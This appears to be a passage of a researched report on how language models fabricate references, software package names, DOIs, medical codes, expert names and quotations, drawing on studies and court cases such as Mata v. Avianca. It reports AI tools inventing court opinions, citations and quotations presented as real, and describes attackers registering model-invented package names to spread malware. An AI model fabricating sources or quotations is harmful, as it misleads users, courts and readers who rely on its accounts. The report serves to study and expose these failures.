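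Repetition explains the earlier part better. Researchers have had two decades to cite and summarize a paper from 2005, and Niimi's results suggest that models recall a paper better the more often it is cited. Repetition also seems to explain the differences between subjects. Naser found the lowest rate of unconfirmed references in AI and language processing, at 27%, and the highest in structural engineering, at 50%. Engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, which probably appear less often in training data.

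The invention rate for a year also depends on how many real papers the model recalls from that year. Suppose a model writes 50 invented references for each year, and recalls 100 real papers from 2005 but only 10 from 2022. The invention rates are then 33% and 83%, even though the model invents the same number of references for both years. In Xu and colleagues' data, however, the number of invented references also rose roughly exponentially towards the present. Some of that rise could be imitation, since recent work is also more common in real reference lists.

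GPT-4o's training cut-off alone does not explain why a smaller share of its references were real when it was restricted to papers from 2021 to 2025. Its training data end in October 2023, so it could know papers from nearly three of those five years. If the missing years were its only handicap and it spread its references evenly across the window, the share of real ones should have fallen by a little under half, but it fell by 92%. The model may have chosen mostly the latest years, or it may have known few papers even from 2021 to 2023.

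The real papers that models cite tend to be old. In the experiment by Liu, Chen and colleagues, models cited older papers than people had for the same kind of citation. The gap was widest, at 1.6 to 3.3 years, where a sentence contrasted one work with another. This gap was still the widest when the researchers excluded everything published since 2024, so the models' lack of recent papers cannot be the whole cause. A model's invented references can therefore look more up to date than the real papers it cites. Naser's unconfirmed references were 10.5 years old on average, against 11.7 for the confirmed ones, although the same problems with the two groups apply here.

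### Memory and search

Of the results described so far, only those of Xu and colleagues include web search. They ran their test both with and without web search and step-by-step reasoning, and the rates given above combine the two. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. With both features switched on, the average invention rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. Xu and colleagues warn that the settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so these results do not show that search fails to help. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried live search with GPT-5.1, but they compared only whether the citations supported or criticised other work.

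Published papers probably contain invented references from both models with search and models without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise from mid-2024 may reflect AI search tools and research assistants that gather citations from the web. If they are right, their findings about authors partly apply to models with search, but nobody knows which tool each paper's author used.

A model that uses search can also give a false reference without inventing it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only as citations in other papers. If a model copies such an entry exactly, every field will match the search result, even though the work does not exist.

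### A copy or a sharpened copy?

Inventions follow real references closely in some features and depart from them in others:

| Feature | Compared with real references | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Reproduced | Well-formed lists even when most titles are inventions | Xu and colleagues |
| Topic | Reproduced, judging from examples | Titles that nearly paraphrase real ones | Zhao, Tang and Qian |
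| Journal or conference | Name reproduced, link to the paper missed | Real venues with titles they never published | Zhao, Tang and Qian |
| DOI | Form often reproduced, target missed | DOIs that lead nowhere, or none at all | Zhao, Tang and Qian |
| Year | Plausible, perhaps too recent | More inventions towards the present | Xu and colleagues |
| Existence of authors | Partly missed | 22.2% less likely to match a profile | Zhao and colleagues |
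| Prominence of authors | Exaggerated | 68.8% more publications | Zhao and colleagues |
| Team size | Missed | Fewer authors | Zhao and colleagues |
| Author order | Partly missed | Senior author last less often, by 12 points | Zhao and colleagues |

A model may use each name, journal and year in its invented references about as often as real reference lists do. *Galactica* (2022), the paper on a language model for science, offers some support. Larger versions of the model predicted citations more accurately, and the overall mix of works they cited was closer to the real mix. However, this result concerns which works a model cites, not the names, journals and years in the references it invents.

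Alternatively, a model may exaggerate the distribution it copies, making common values even more common. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of invented references with real citations suggests this, because the researchers credited in the invented ones had 68.8% more publications. Famous researchers receive more citations, so a perfect copy of real reference lists would also name them often, but it would not produce this difference.

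A low temperature setting could produce this effect. Suppose one researcher receives 20% of the citations in a field and 40 others receive 2% each. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales them to add up to one. The top researcher's share becomes 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 40 × 0.0004), or 71%. Post-training might also concentrate a model's choices, since it made GPT-4 less well calibrated. This doesn't prove that either process caused the pattern in published papers, because the settings behind those references are unknown.

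Sharpening might also explain names that belong to nobody in the field. A paper at NeurIPS 2025 attributes "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" to Alex Brown and James Wilson, in a *Journal of Software Engineering* from 2023. Xu and colleagues could not find the work and regard the generic names as a sign of a language model. Ansari's "John Smith and Jane Doe" are similar. When a model strongly associates a topic with certain people, the most probable name is that of a leading researcher. Without such an association, it may be a name that is common in English. Sharpening would then produce both the overly prominent authors and the missing profiles that Zhao and colleagues found. Researchers could test this by checking whether stock names appear mainly in subjects that a model has learned little about.

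The prominence of the credited authors could have other causes. Zhao and colleagues' data include only invented references that writers kept, and writers may be more likely to keep a reference with a familiar name on it. People may also ask models for influential papers, or use models more when they write about popular topics. A better test would measure how prominent the credited authors are in a model's invented references before anyone has selected among them.

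When models cite real papers straight from a prompt, they favor heavily cited ones. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, the papers models chose had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose, and the gap was largest where the citation supported a claim. The models' choices also tended to have fewer authors. The references Naser confirmed had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. Since models recall often-cited papers best, memory alone could cause much of this.

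In published papers that contain invented references, the genuine references also favour prominent authors, so the preference isn't limited to invented ones. Zhao and colleagues found this by comparing the genuine references with reference lists of the same length from the same subfield and month.

Real reference lists also reflect who wrote them, a feature that models reproduce poorly. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' data, people cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases, while models cited the paper's authors or their collaborators in at most 1.6%. This comparison also covers only papers that exist.

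Models rarely repeat the same few invented references, as they would if they sharpened the distribution of whole references. Xu and colleagues gave models the same prompt several times and calculated a stability score, which is one minus the ratio of different titles to total references, so ten references with four different titles score 0.6. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for real references and 0.04 for invented ones. DeepSeek had the highest scores of the 13 models in both categories, with 0.58 for real references and 0.23 for invented ones.

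Naser found something similar after giving each model the same prompt three times. Titles that a model produced only once matched a real paper 29% of the time, compared with 89% for titles it produced at least twice. The supplied lists may have inflated the second figure, since a model choosing from the same list three times is likely to repeat titles.

When a false reference recurs in published papers, people may have copied it. Xu and colleagues found the wrong title for a real paper, AugMix, in 16 papers. They identified a citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, as the likely source.

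Models probably favour a few author names much more strongly than they favour any whole reference, because a title contains many words and small variations in each can produce thousands of different titles. Two invented references from the same model may therefore credit the same famous researcher with different nonexistent papers.

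## Do invented names and identifiers obey the rules of real ones?

An invented author only needs a believable name, but an identifier such as a DOI is either right or wrong because it must also follow hard rules. Soft conventions, such as typical surnames, the usual length of a code or the "10." at the start of every DOI, are regularities that a model can learn from examples. Hard rules require a calculation, as when the last digit of an ISBN depends on all the others, or a lookup in a registry, an official list of what exists. A model that has learned the conventions but neither calculates nor looks anything up should write identifiers that have the right form but usually break the hard rules.

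### Invented software packages

Programmers build on packages, bundles of code that other people have published in a registry. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Package names are easy to study because each is a single field that researchers can look up automatically.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks. One set came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and a language model wrote the other from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the installation commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. Then they checked every name against package registries' lists from January 2024.

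The models wrote 576,000 code samples and named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Few of these names were slight misspellings of real ones. The researchers counted how many characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each invented Python name into the closest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two edits away, while 48.6% needed at least six. This measure compares spelling, not meaning, and long names can easily differ by many characters. Without the same measurement for real packages, it is hard to say whether the invented names are unusually different from the closest real ones. Some of the invented Python names (8.7%) belong to real packages in a different registry, npm.

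Invented package names often recurred. Spracklen and colleagues picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Invented references recur much less, probably because titles are longer. A package name may have only two or three words, and the task largely determines them.

When models repeatedly invent the same package name, criminals can register it, attach malicious code and wait for a model to recommend it. Willison (2024) describes an early test by security researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending an invented package called "huggingface-cli". The correct command puts "cli" in square brackets after a package's name, so the models had the right words but the wrong syntax. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name and recorded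 30,000 downloads in three months, although automated systems may account for some of them.

Newer models still invent packages. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same tasks to five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names only from installation commands and import statements, and did not ask the models to list packages. Smaller models can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. The figure would have been 32.3% if it had included modules that come with Python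 and so don't need an entry in PyPI.

Different models sometimes invent the same name. In the 2024 study, 81% of invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, but Churilov found 104 names, out of 2,282, that all five newer models invented. Of these, 81 were within two edits of a registered package. Churilov warns that this means little, because the registries now hold about five million names and most short strings are close to one of them. A few of the shared names take a real convention too far. The Ember project uses names such as "@ember/service" for parts of its main package, and models treat them as separately installable packages.

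A similar pattern appears in the invented names of skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent instructions for a task. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) tested seven combinations of models and settings and found that the 500 most common invented names made up 57% of all invented recommendations.

The registry can also change. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names had become real packages about six months later, at least one of which contained malware. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations* that an invented name will pass a lookup once an attacker has registered it. For this reason, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it was registered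 after the model's training data ended, since the data could not have included it.

### The names models give to people

Names of people follow even looser rules, because almost any combination of first name and surname is possible. But models use a few names far more often than people do. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story". The name "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of the stories, and its share of all words was about 900 times as high as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

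Sharpening makes common values more common, so it does not easily explain why models use "Elias" so often. The name is rare in novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model that Hamilton and Mimno could inspect. In OLMo 3's pretraining fiction, "Mara" was twice as common. "Elias" appeared more often in the post-training stories, at 53 times per million words, but it appeared 2,428 times per million in the four models' stories. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a few post-training examples can have a disproportionate effect. They suggest that post-training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and towards these safer stories, but they did not test this.

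The models' favourite names also differ from the names that parents choose. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, compared stories in four languages with official name registers. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the top five in the register. In French, Leo topped both lists, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births. When the researchers banned each model's 20 favourite names, the models turned to invented ones, and the share of first names in English stories that appear in the US register fell from 52% to 20%.

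Fiction has no correct answer, so these results may not carry over to references. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) studied a closer case in *The Ghost Couple*, asking models to invent experts such as researchers and professors. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of 30 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in up to 93%. Later Claude models used Vasquez much less, so a stock name may indicate a particular generation of models.

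Brzozowski and Chung also argue, on weaker evidence, that models have learned fixed pairs, such as Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for two people, Vasquez appeared in 60% of responses and Chen in 30%. If the two names were independent, both would appear in 18% of responses. They appeared together in 23%, a difference of one or two responses out of 30. Across all nine Claude versions tested, the pair appeared in about 26 of 270 responses, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The models do seem to pair the names, though some of the prompts may have suited both.

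### A digit that depends on all the others

A check digit is a final digit computed from the others so that software can catch typing errors. ISBN-10, the older ten-digit form of the book number, has a simple scheme. The conference volume that contains Spracklen and colleagues' package study has the modern ISBN 978-1-939133-52-6, and in the older form its first nine digits are 193913352. To find the tenth, one multiplies the first digit by 10, the second by 9 and so on down to 2, then adds the results:

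10×1 + 9×9 + 8×3 + 7×9 + 6×1 + 5×3 + 4×3 + 3×5 + 2×2 = 230

The check digit must bring the total to a multiple of 11. The next multiple is 231, so the digit is 1. (If the calculation calls for 10, publishers print an X.) Replacing the 5 with a 6 would raise the total to 234, which is not a multiple of 11. Any other change to a single digit would also break the rule.

A model learns from examples that an ISBN-10 ends in a digit, but learning how common each digit is does not help it choose the right one, which depends on the first nine. Except by chance, the model can get it right only if it has memorised the whole number, does the calculation or runs a program that does it. A random guess will be wrong about 91% of the time with ISBN-10, which also allows an X in the last place, and 90% of the time with schemes that use only the ten ordinary digits.

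### Do invented medical codes pass the check?

No comparable test of invented ISBNs seems to exist, but researchers have tested medical codes. SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary that gives each medical term a numeric code. Atelectasis, the collapse of lung tissue, has the code 46621007. The final 7 is a check digit, the two zeros before it show that the code stands for a concept, and 46621 identifies the concept. The calculation is more complicated than for ISBN-10, but again only one final digit is right.

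In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to code the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries. In one setting, the researchers marked the phrases to code. In another, the model had to find the phrases itself, and in a third it also had to give their exact positions in the text. The table shows how many of the codes do not exist in the US edition of SNOMED CT. The last column gives the share of distinct codes that break the format and so could not exist in any edition.

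| Setting | Model | Non-existent, of all codes written | Non-existent, of distinct codes | Malformed, of distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases marked | GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 36.9% |
| Phrases marked | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Phrases marked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Model finds phrases | GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| Model finds phrases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 24.8% |
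| Model finds phrases | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 34.1% |
| Model finds phrases and positions | GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| Model finds phrases and positions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Model finds phrases and positions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 55.0% | 54.5% |

The first two columns of percentages differ because models repeat real codes more often than invented ones. Suppose a model writes one real code eight times and two invented codes once each. Invented codes then make up two of the ten codes it wrote (20%) but two of the three distinct codes (67%). Born and colleagues' figure of 20% to 55% nonexistent codes counts each distinct code once. When repeats are counted, 11% to 19% of the codes the models wrote do not exist.

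Their conclusion also states that about a third of the erroneous codes are malformed, but dividing the last column of their tables by the one before it gives a share of 96% to 99%. The stated third is close to the malformed share of all distinct codes, including the real ones, which averages 36%.

A wrong check digit is by far the most common defect. The Claude models' malformed codes rarely had any other, so the two digits that indicate the type of code were nearly always valid. Those digits follow a soft convention, since they are the same in many codes. GPT-5.2 did worse, with an invalid type in 27% of its invented codes in one setting. It sometimes gave a code from LOINC, a different medical vocabulary, much as other models recommended JavaScript packages for Python.

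Born and colleagues report that more than 99% of invented codes have a wrong check digit in most settings. If they counted distinct codes, this must be a share of the malformed ones, because in eight of the nine rows fewer than 99% of non-existent codes are malformed. In that case, roughly 95% to 99% of all non-existent codes fail the check in most settings, which is still more than the 90% expected from a random final digit.

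The paper does not explain the excess, but there are at least two possible reasons. Some guesses that pass the check may happen to be real codes, which would remove them from the count of non-existent codes. Out of 1,000 codes with random final digits, 900 would fail and 100 would pass. For 98% of the non-existent codes to fail, about 82 of those 100 would have to be real, which seems a lot. Models may also often misremember real codes. A code with one wrong digit always fails the check, because check digits are designed to catch that error. Researchers could test this second explanation by counting how many digits separate each invented code from the correct one.

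Invented issuer numbers also look like near-copies of real ones. National and corporate health organisations can add their own codes to SNOMED CT, and each of these codes contains a number that identifies its issuer. The models made up about a dozen issuer numbers. One, 3000119, differs by a single digit from 1000119, which belongs to the American company Kaiser Permanente.

The models invented codes for common concepts almost as often as for rare ones (correlation −0.04), whereas Niimi found that models recall often-cited papers better. The two findings may be compatible, because Born and colleagues measured how often a concept occurs in discharge summaries, where doctors write "MCV", a routine blood measurement, without its code. A common term can therefore have a code that the model has seldom seen.

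The models almost stopped inventing codes when software retrieved five candidates for each phrase. The two Claude models invented one code each and GPT-5.2 none. They still often chose the wrong candidate, and only 16% to 20% of their answers matched the reference answers. The low score partly reflects differences in coding style, because the reference answers came largely from a product of the researchers' own company. Coding style does not affect the figures for non-existent codes, which depend only on the official list.

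### Right prefix, wrong paper

A DOI has no check digit, so only a lookup can expose an invented one. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small test in which a model had to supply the details of 50 publications. The model left the DOI blank for 38 and gave a wrong one for the other 12. Eight of the wrong DOIs led nowhere and four led to other works.

A DOI that leads to the wrong work is more deceptive than a dead one, because a reader who clicks on it sees a real article. Ansari found working links to unrelated papers in 29 of the 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS. The problem has existed since ChatGPT's release. *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in *JMIR Medical Education*, describes an invented paper that ChatGPT attributed to that journal. The chatbot gave two DOIs for it, which led to real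 articles on other subjects, one in the same journal and one in a sister journal. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* also reports DOIs that began correctly but had the endings of other papers' DOIs.

Every article from the same publisher or journal may share the opening characters of its DOI, while the ending identifies one article. Where a publisher numbers its articles in sequence, many guessed endings will belong to real articles, so the share of working DOIs is a poor measure of accuracy. In an early test, *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* found that 70.9% of the DOIs GPT-3.5 gave in the natural sciences were real, compared with 38.3% in the humanities. A DOI counted as real can still belong to a different paper from the one cited.

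Packages for the programming language Go, whose names are usually web addresses, have the same weakness. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models generally chose websites that host Go packages but often invented the rest of the address. More than half of the addresses they gave on GitHub, the largest of these sites, did not exist.

People can also register a DOI for a fabricated record. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, issues a genuine DOI for anything a user uploads. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records there attributed to two journals that do not exist. The most frequently listed author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. The stated publication dates ran from 2020 to 2023, but the registration agency's timestamps date 99% of the DOIs to March and April 2026. A program that checks only whether a DOI exists would accept all of these records.

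### Records that only an archivist can check

Archival references are even harder to check, because a document may exist in a single copy and no central registry covers all archives. A catalogue number follows one institution's conventions, which a model can imitate, and it may have no check digit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which keeps large archives on wars and humanitarian work, warned researchers about such inventions in a statement that Library Learning Space (2026) dates to December 2025. According to the ICRC's *Important notice*, chatbots may make up catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms. In *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Vergano names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

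The notice goes too far in saying that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Some models decline most questions they cannot answer. But a model that answers anyway can create a lot of work for archivists, who have to consider whether a document they can't find is in another institution or the reference is incomplete. The ICRC also felt it necessary to assure readers that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information.

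Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that the library estimates 15% of its emailed reference questions now come from ChatGPT. Some cite invented books and articles, and others cite unique documents that do not exist, which her staff find much harder to rule out. The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to say whether a reference came from AI, and it will probably limit staff time on each search.

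## Why do invented quotations sound like their supposed speakers?

A quotation has no identifier that a checker can search for, such as an archive's catalogue number. To prove that someone never said a sentence, a checker would need a record of everything that person has said or written. Readers often have little evidence except whether the words sound like the speaker, and language models are good at imitating how a speaker sounds.

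### What a speaker's name changes

A speaker's name affects every word that a model writes after it. Suppose an article about police cameras introduces someone from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Words such as "surveillance" and "privacy" become more likely, and so does a critical opinion. The name of a court makes longer sentences, legal terms and citations more likely. The article also influences the quotation's form, since quotations in news stories are often only a sentence or two long and add an opinion or a vivid phrase after a paraphrase of the speaker's point.

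This account is an inference from how models work, but next-word prediction can pick up a personal style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), Stropkay, Chen and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on one author's books. Each model predicted unseen text by that author more accurately than text by others. A chatbot's training data contains far less text by most of the people it quotes, so it probably relies on how people in similar positions talk.

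EFF has described invented quotations attributed to its own staff that fit this explanation. In June 2025, the technology site WinBuzzer published quotations from two EFF employees, Eva Galperin and Corynne McSherry, that neither had written. The site's editor blamed his AI tools. Both quotations contained the phrase "get-out-of-jail-free card", which suggests that the model was imitating a typical critic of technology companies, not either person in particular. Invented quotations can also get the speaker's stance wrong, as when another site credited McSherry with a statement that contradicts EFF's position.

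The speaker of an invented quotation may also be invented. The *Arabian Post* quoted a "Linh Nguyen" of EFF, but nobody there remembers her. The article paraphrased her view that neighbourhood monitoring tools are useful but can spread misinformation, then quoted her as saying that such policing "walks a thin line". It attributed the remark to "a discussion on digital civil rights" but gave no date or venue to check. A June 2026 post on Techdirt's *hallucinations* page lists five more nonexistent EFF experts, including Sarah Chen and Emma Rodriguez, all quoted by one site within two months. Nobody has proved that a model wrote these articles, but the names resemble the stock names that models give to invented experts.

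### Close to something really said

Unlike a DOI, a quotation can be partly right. It may change one word, or put quotation marks around a fair summary. A misquoted writer whose complaint appears on the website of the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) described a second invented quotation as "closer to my actual writings" than the first. Removing the quotation marks does not always solve the problem. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed them after opponents exposed invented quotations in a brief, but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

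The Belgian journalist Peter Vandermeersch also said that he should have presented the invented quotations in his newsletter as paraphrases. He had edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and was a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis when a freelance reporter, Menno van den Bos, checked the newsletter. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), 15 of its 53 posts contained invented quotations. One post quoted eight people from an issue of the *Review*, but none of the quotations appeared in that issue. He explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and trusted the summaries.

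One of the eight people, who wrote the CJR article, rejects that defence because there was no original statement to paraphrase. The author spent some time searching for a remark about "immersive knowledge" that Vandermeersch had quoted. Google's AI summary pointed to a speech by somebody else, which quoted the author on a different subject. The case also shows that a model can invent quotations even when it is given a document to summarise.

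*Ars Technica*, a technology news site, retracted a story in February 2026 for a similar reason. In an editor's note quoted in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote that the story contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool".

### The invented opinions in *Mata v. Avianca*

In the best-known early case, ChatGPT invented whole court opinions. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He asked ChatGPT, then a few months old, to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" on this point, and later to "show me more cases". His prompts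 therefore set the conclusion of the invented opinions.

When the court demanded copies of the opinions, Schwartz and a colleague submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), found that the excerpts had "some traits that are superficially consistent with actual judicial decisions" and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The main invention was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. It had a normal case name and a docket number, and it named three real judges, two from that court and one from the Fifth Circuit. The docket numbers of *Varghese* and two other invented decisions that Castel examined, *Miller* and *Petersen*, belonged to different cases.

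The citation was 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which means page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series. Castel looked up what the law reports actually contain at that page and at the other false citations:

| Invented citation | Real decision there | Year fits? | Court fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* (D.C. Cir. 2019) | Yes | No |
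| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* (3d Cir. 1999) | Yes | No |
| *Petersen*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* (D.D.C. 2012) | Yes | Yes |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) | Yes | Yes |
| *General Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley* (4th Cir. 1977) | Yes | No |
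| *Hyatt*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief orders (11th Cir.) | Not stated | Yes |
| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* (11th Cir. 2014) | Yes | Yes |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* (11th Cir. 2008) | Yes | Yes |
| *BDC 56*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th* (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) | Yes | No |

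The year fits the volume in all eight cases where Castel gave the real decision's year, and in the Holder reference. The court fits in five of the nine citations. Page numbers may have helped the model match the court, because the real Eleventh Circuit decisions in the table all appear after page 1000 of their volumes, while those of the Third and Fourth Circuits begin at pages 352 and 709. A model could learn that high page numbers often go with the Eleventh Circuit, although nine citations are too few to show that it did.

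Two of the invented citations use the names of real cases. The Supreme Court decided *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 U.S. 217, in 1996, and the real *BDC 56*, 330 F.3d 111, is from 2003. The invented versions have the same volume numbers, 516 and 330, but in different series of law reports, with years that match those series.

*Varghese* also gave correct citations for real cases but attributed statements to them that they do not contain. It quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, but Castel did not find those words in the decision, which the Court issued in January 1999, four months before the treaty existed.

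Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion begins with Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on a flight from Bangkok. He files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later described, without explanation, as being in another. Many quotation marks are unpaired, and the text ends without a conclusion. *Miller* applies a treaty on international flights to the real crash of a domestic flight between Denver and Colorado Springs. *Petersen* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent.

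Most of these flaws are contradictions between distant parts of a text, or between the text and the world. Individual sentences could still sound like a court's writing. Schwartz said that the case names, judges and detailed facts made the opinions seem reliable, but he could not find *Varghese*. Newer models keep long texts more consistent, so a similar invention today might not contain such obvious contradictions.

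### Invented cases and invented quotations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI has invented or misrepresented. It contained 2,334 decisions in November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. A single decision may concern many errors. For *Mata*, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. False quotations can also occur alone, as in *LaRoche v. Sterett*, a 2025 Vermont case in which Charlotin records no other error.

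There seems to be no published breakdown of the current total into invented cases and invented quotations. In older analyses, invented cases are far more common. Burton informally analysed 342 American cases up to October 2025 in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. Social Science Space also ranks invented citations first in data up to mid-December 2025, with false quotations among the other frequent types.

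These rankings probably understate false quotations. An opposing lawyer can use a quick search to discover that a case does not exist, but has to read a real opinion to discover that a quotation is missing from it. Attempts to correct false quotations can also fail. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were absent from the cited rulings or misrepresented.

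Robert reports that the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, though delays in recording cases may explain part of the fall. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November, but the quarterly figures imply that only about 700 cases date from that period. Charlotin must have added many older cases late, so the recent figures may still rise.

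### How well do models imitate particular writers?

No study appears to have measured how closely invented quotations match the way their supposed speakers talk. The nearest evidence comes from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked three models from 2024 to imitate Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth. The prompts gave only a name and a topic, which is much like what a model has when it invents a quotation. Each model wrote 3,000 tweets per politician and 300 poems per poet.

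The results for Obama show which features the models reproduced. The table gives medians, except in the last row:

| Measure | Real tweets | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (higher is easier) | 51.9 | 49.8 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Emotional tone (higher is more positive) | 20.2 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Perplexity (lower is more predictable) | 63.8 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
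| Spread of the middle half of perplexity scores | 56.0 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 7.8 |

The imitations of Obama were about as easy to read as his real tweets, but they were much more positive, more predictable and more alike. For Trump, the models exaggerated tone in opposite directions. The median tone score of his real tweets was 20.2, identical to Obama's to two decimal places, while GPT-4o's imitations scored 75.8 and Gemini's 3.2. The shared median may be the score that the software gives a tweet with no emotional words. If so, the models used emotional language where the politicians typically used none. A classifier based on eight such measures distinguished real texts from imitations with 84% to 96% accuracy, depending on the writer and model. The prompts specified text "exclusively in the style of" each person, which may have encouraged caricature.

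In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested whether six models could imitate ordinary people from samples of their writing. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, showed the models three of a reviewer's reviews at a time and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if a program that compares writing styles rated it closer to the samples than a cut-off, set where it best separates pairs of real texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% and the other three models never.

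Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With one prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, whereas the reviewers' own texts shared only 58. It also reused sentences with small changes, turning a complaint about "fitbit" into one about "the developers". Claude and the two GPT models repeated too little, using the reviewers' favourite phrases less often than the reviewers did. DeepSeek 3.2 came closer to the human rate of repetition but never passed the test.

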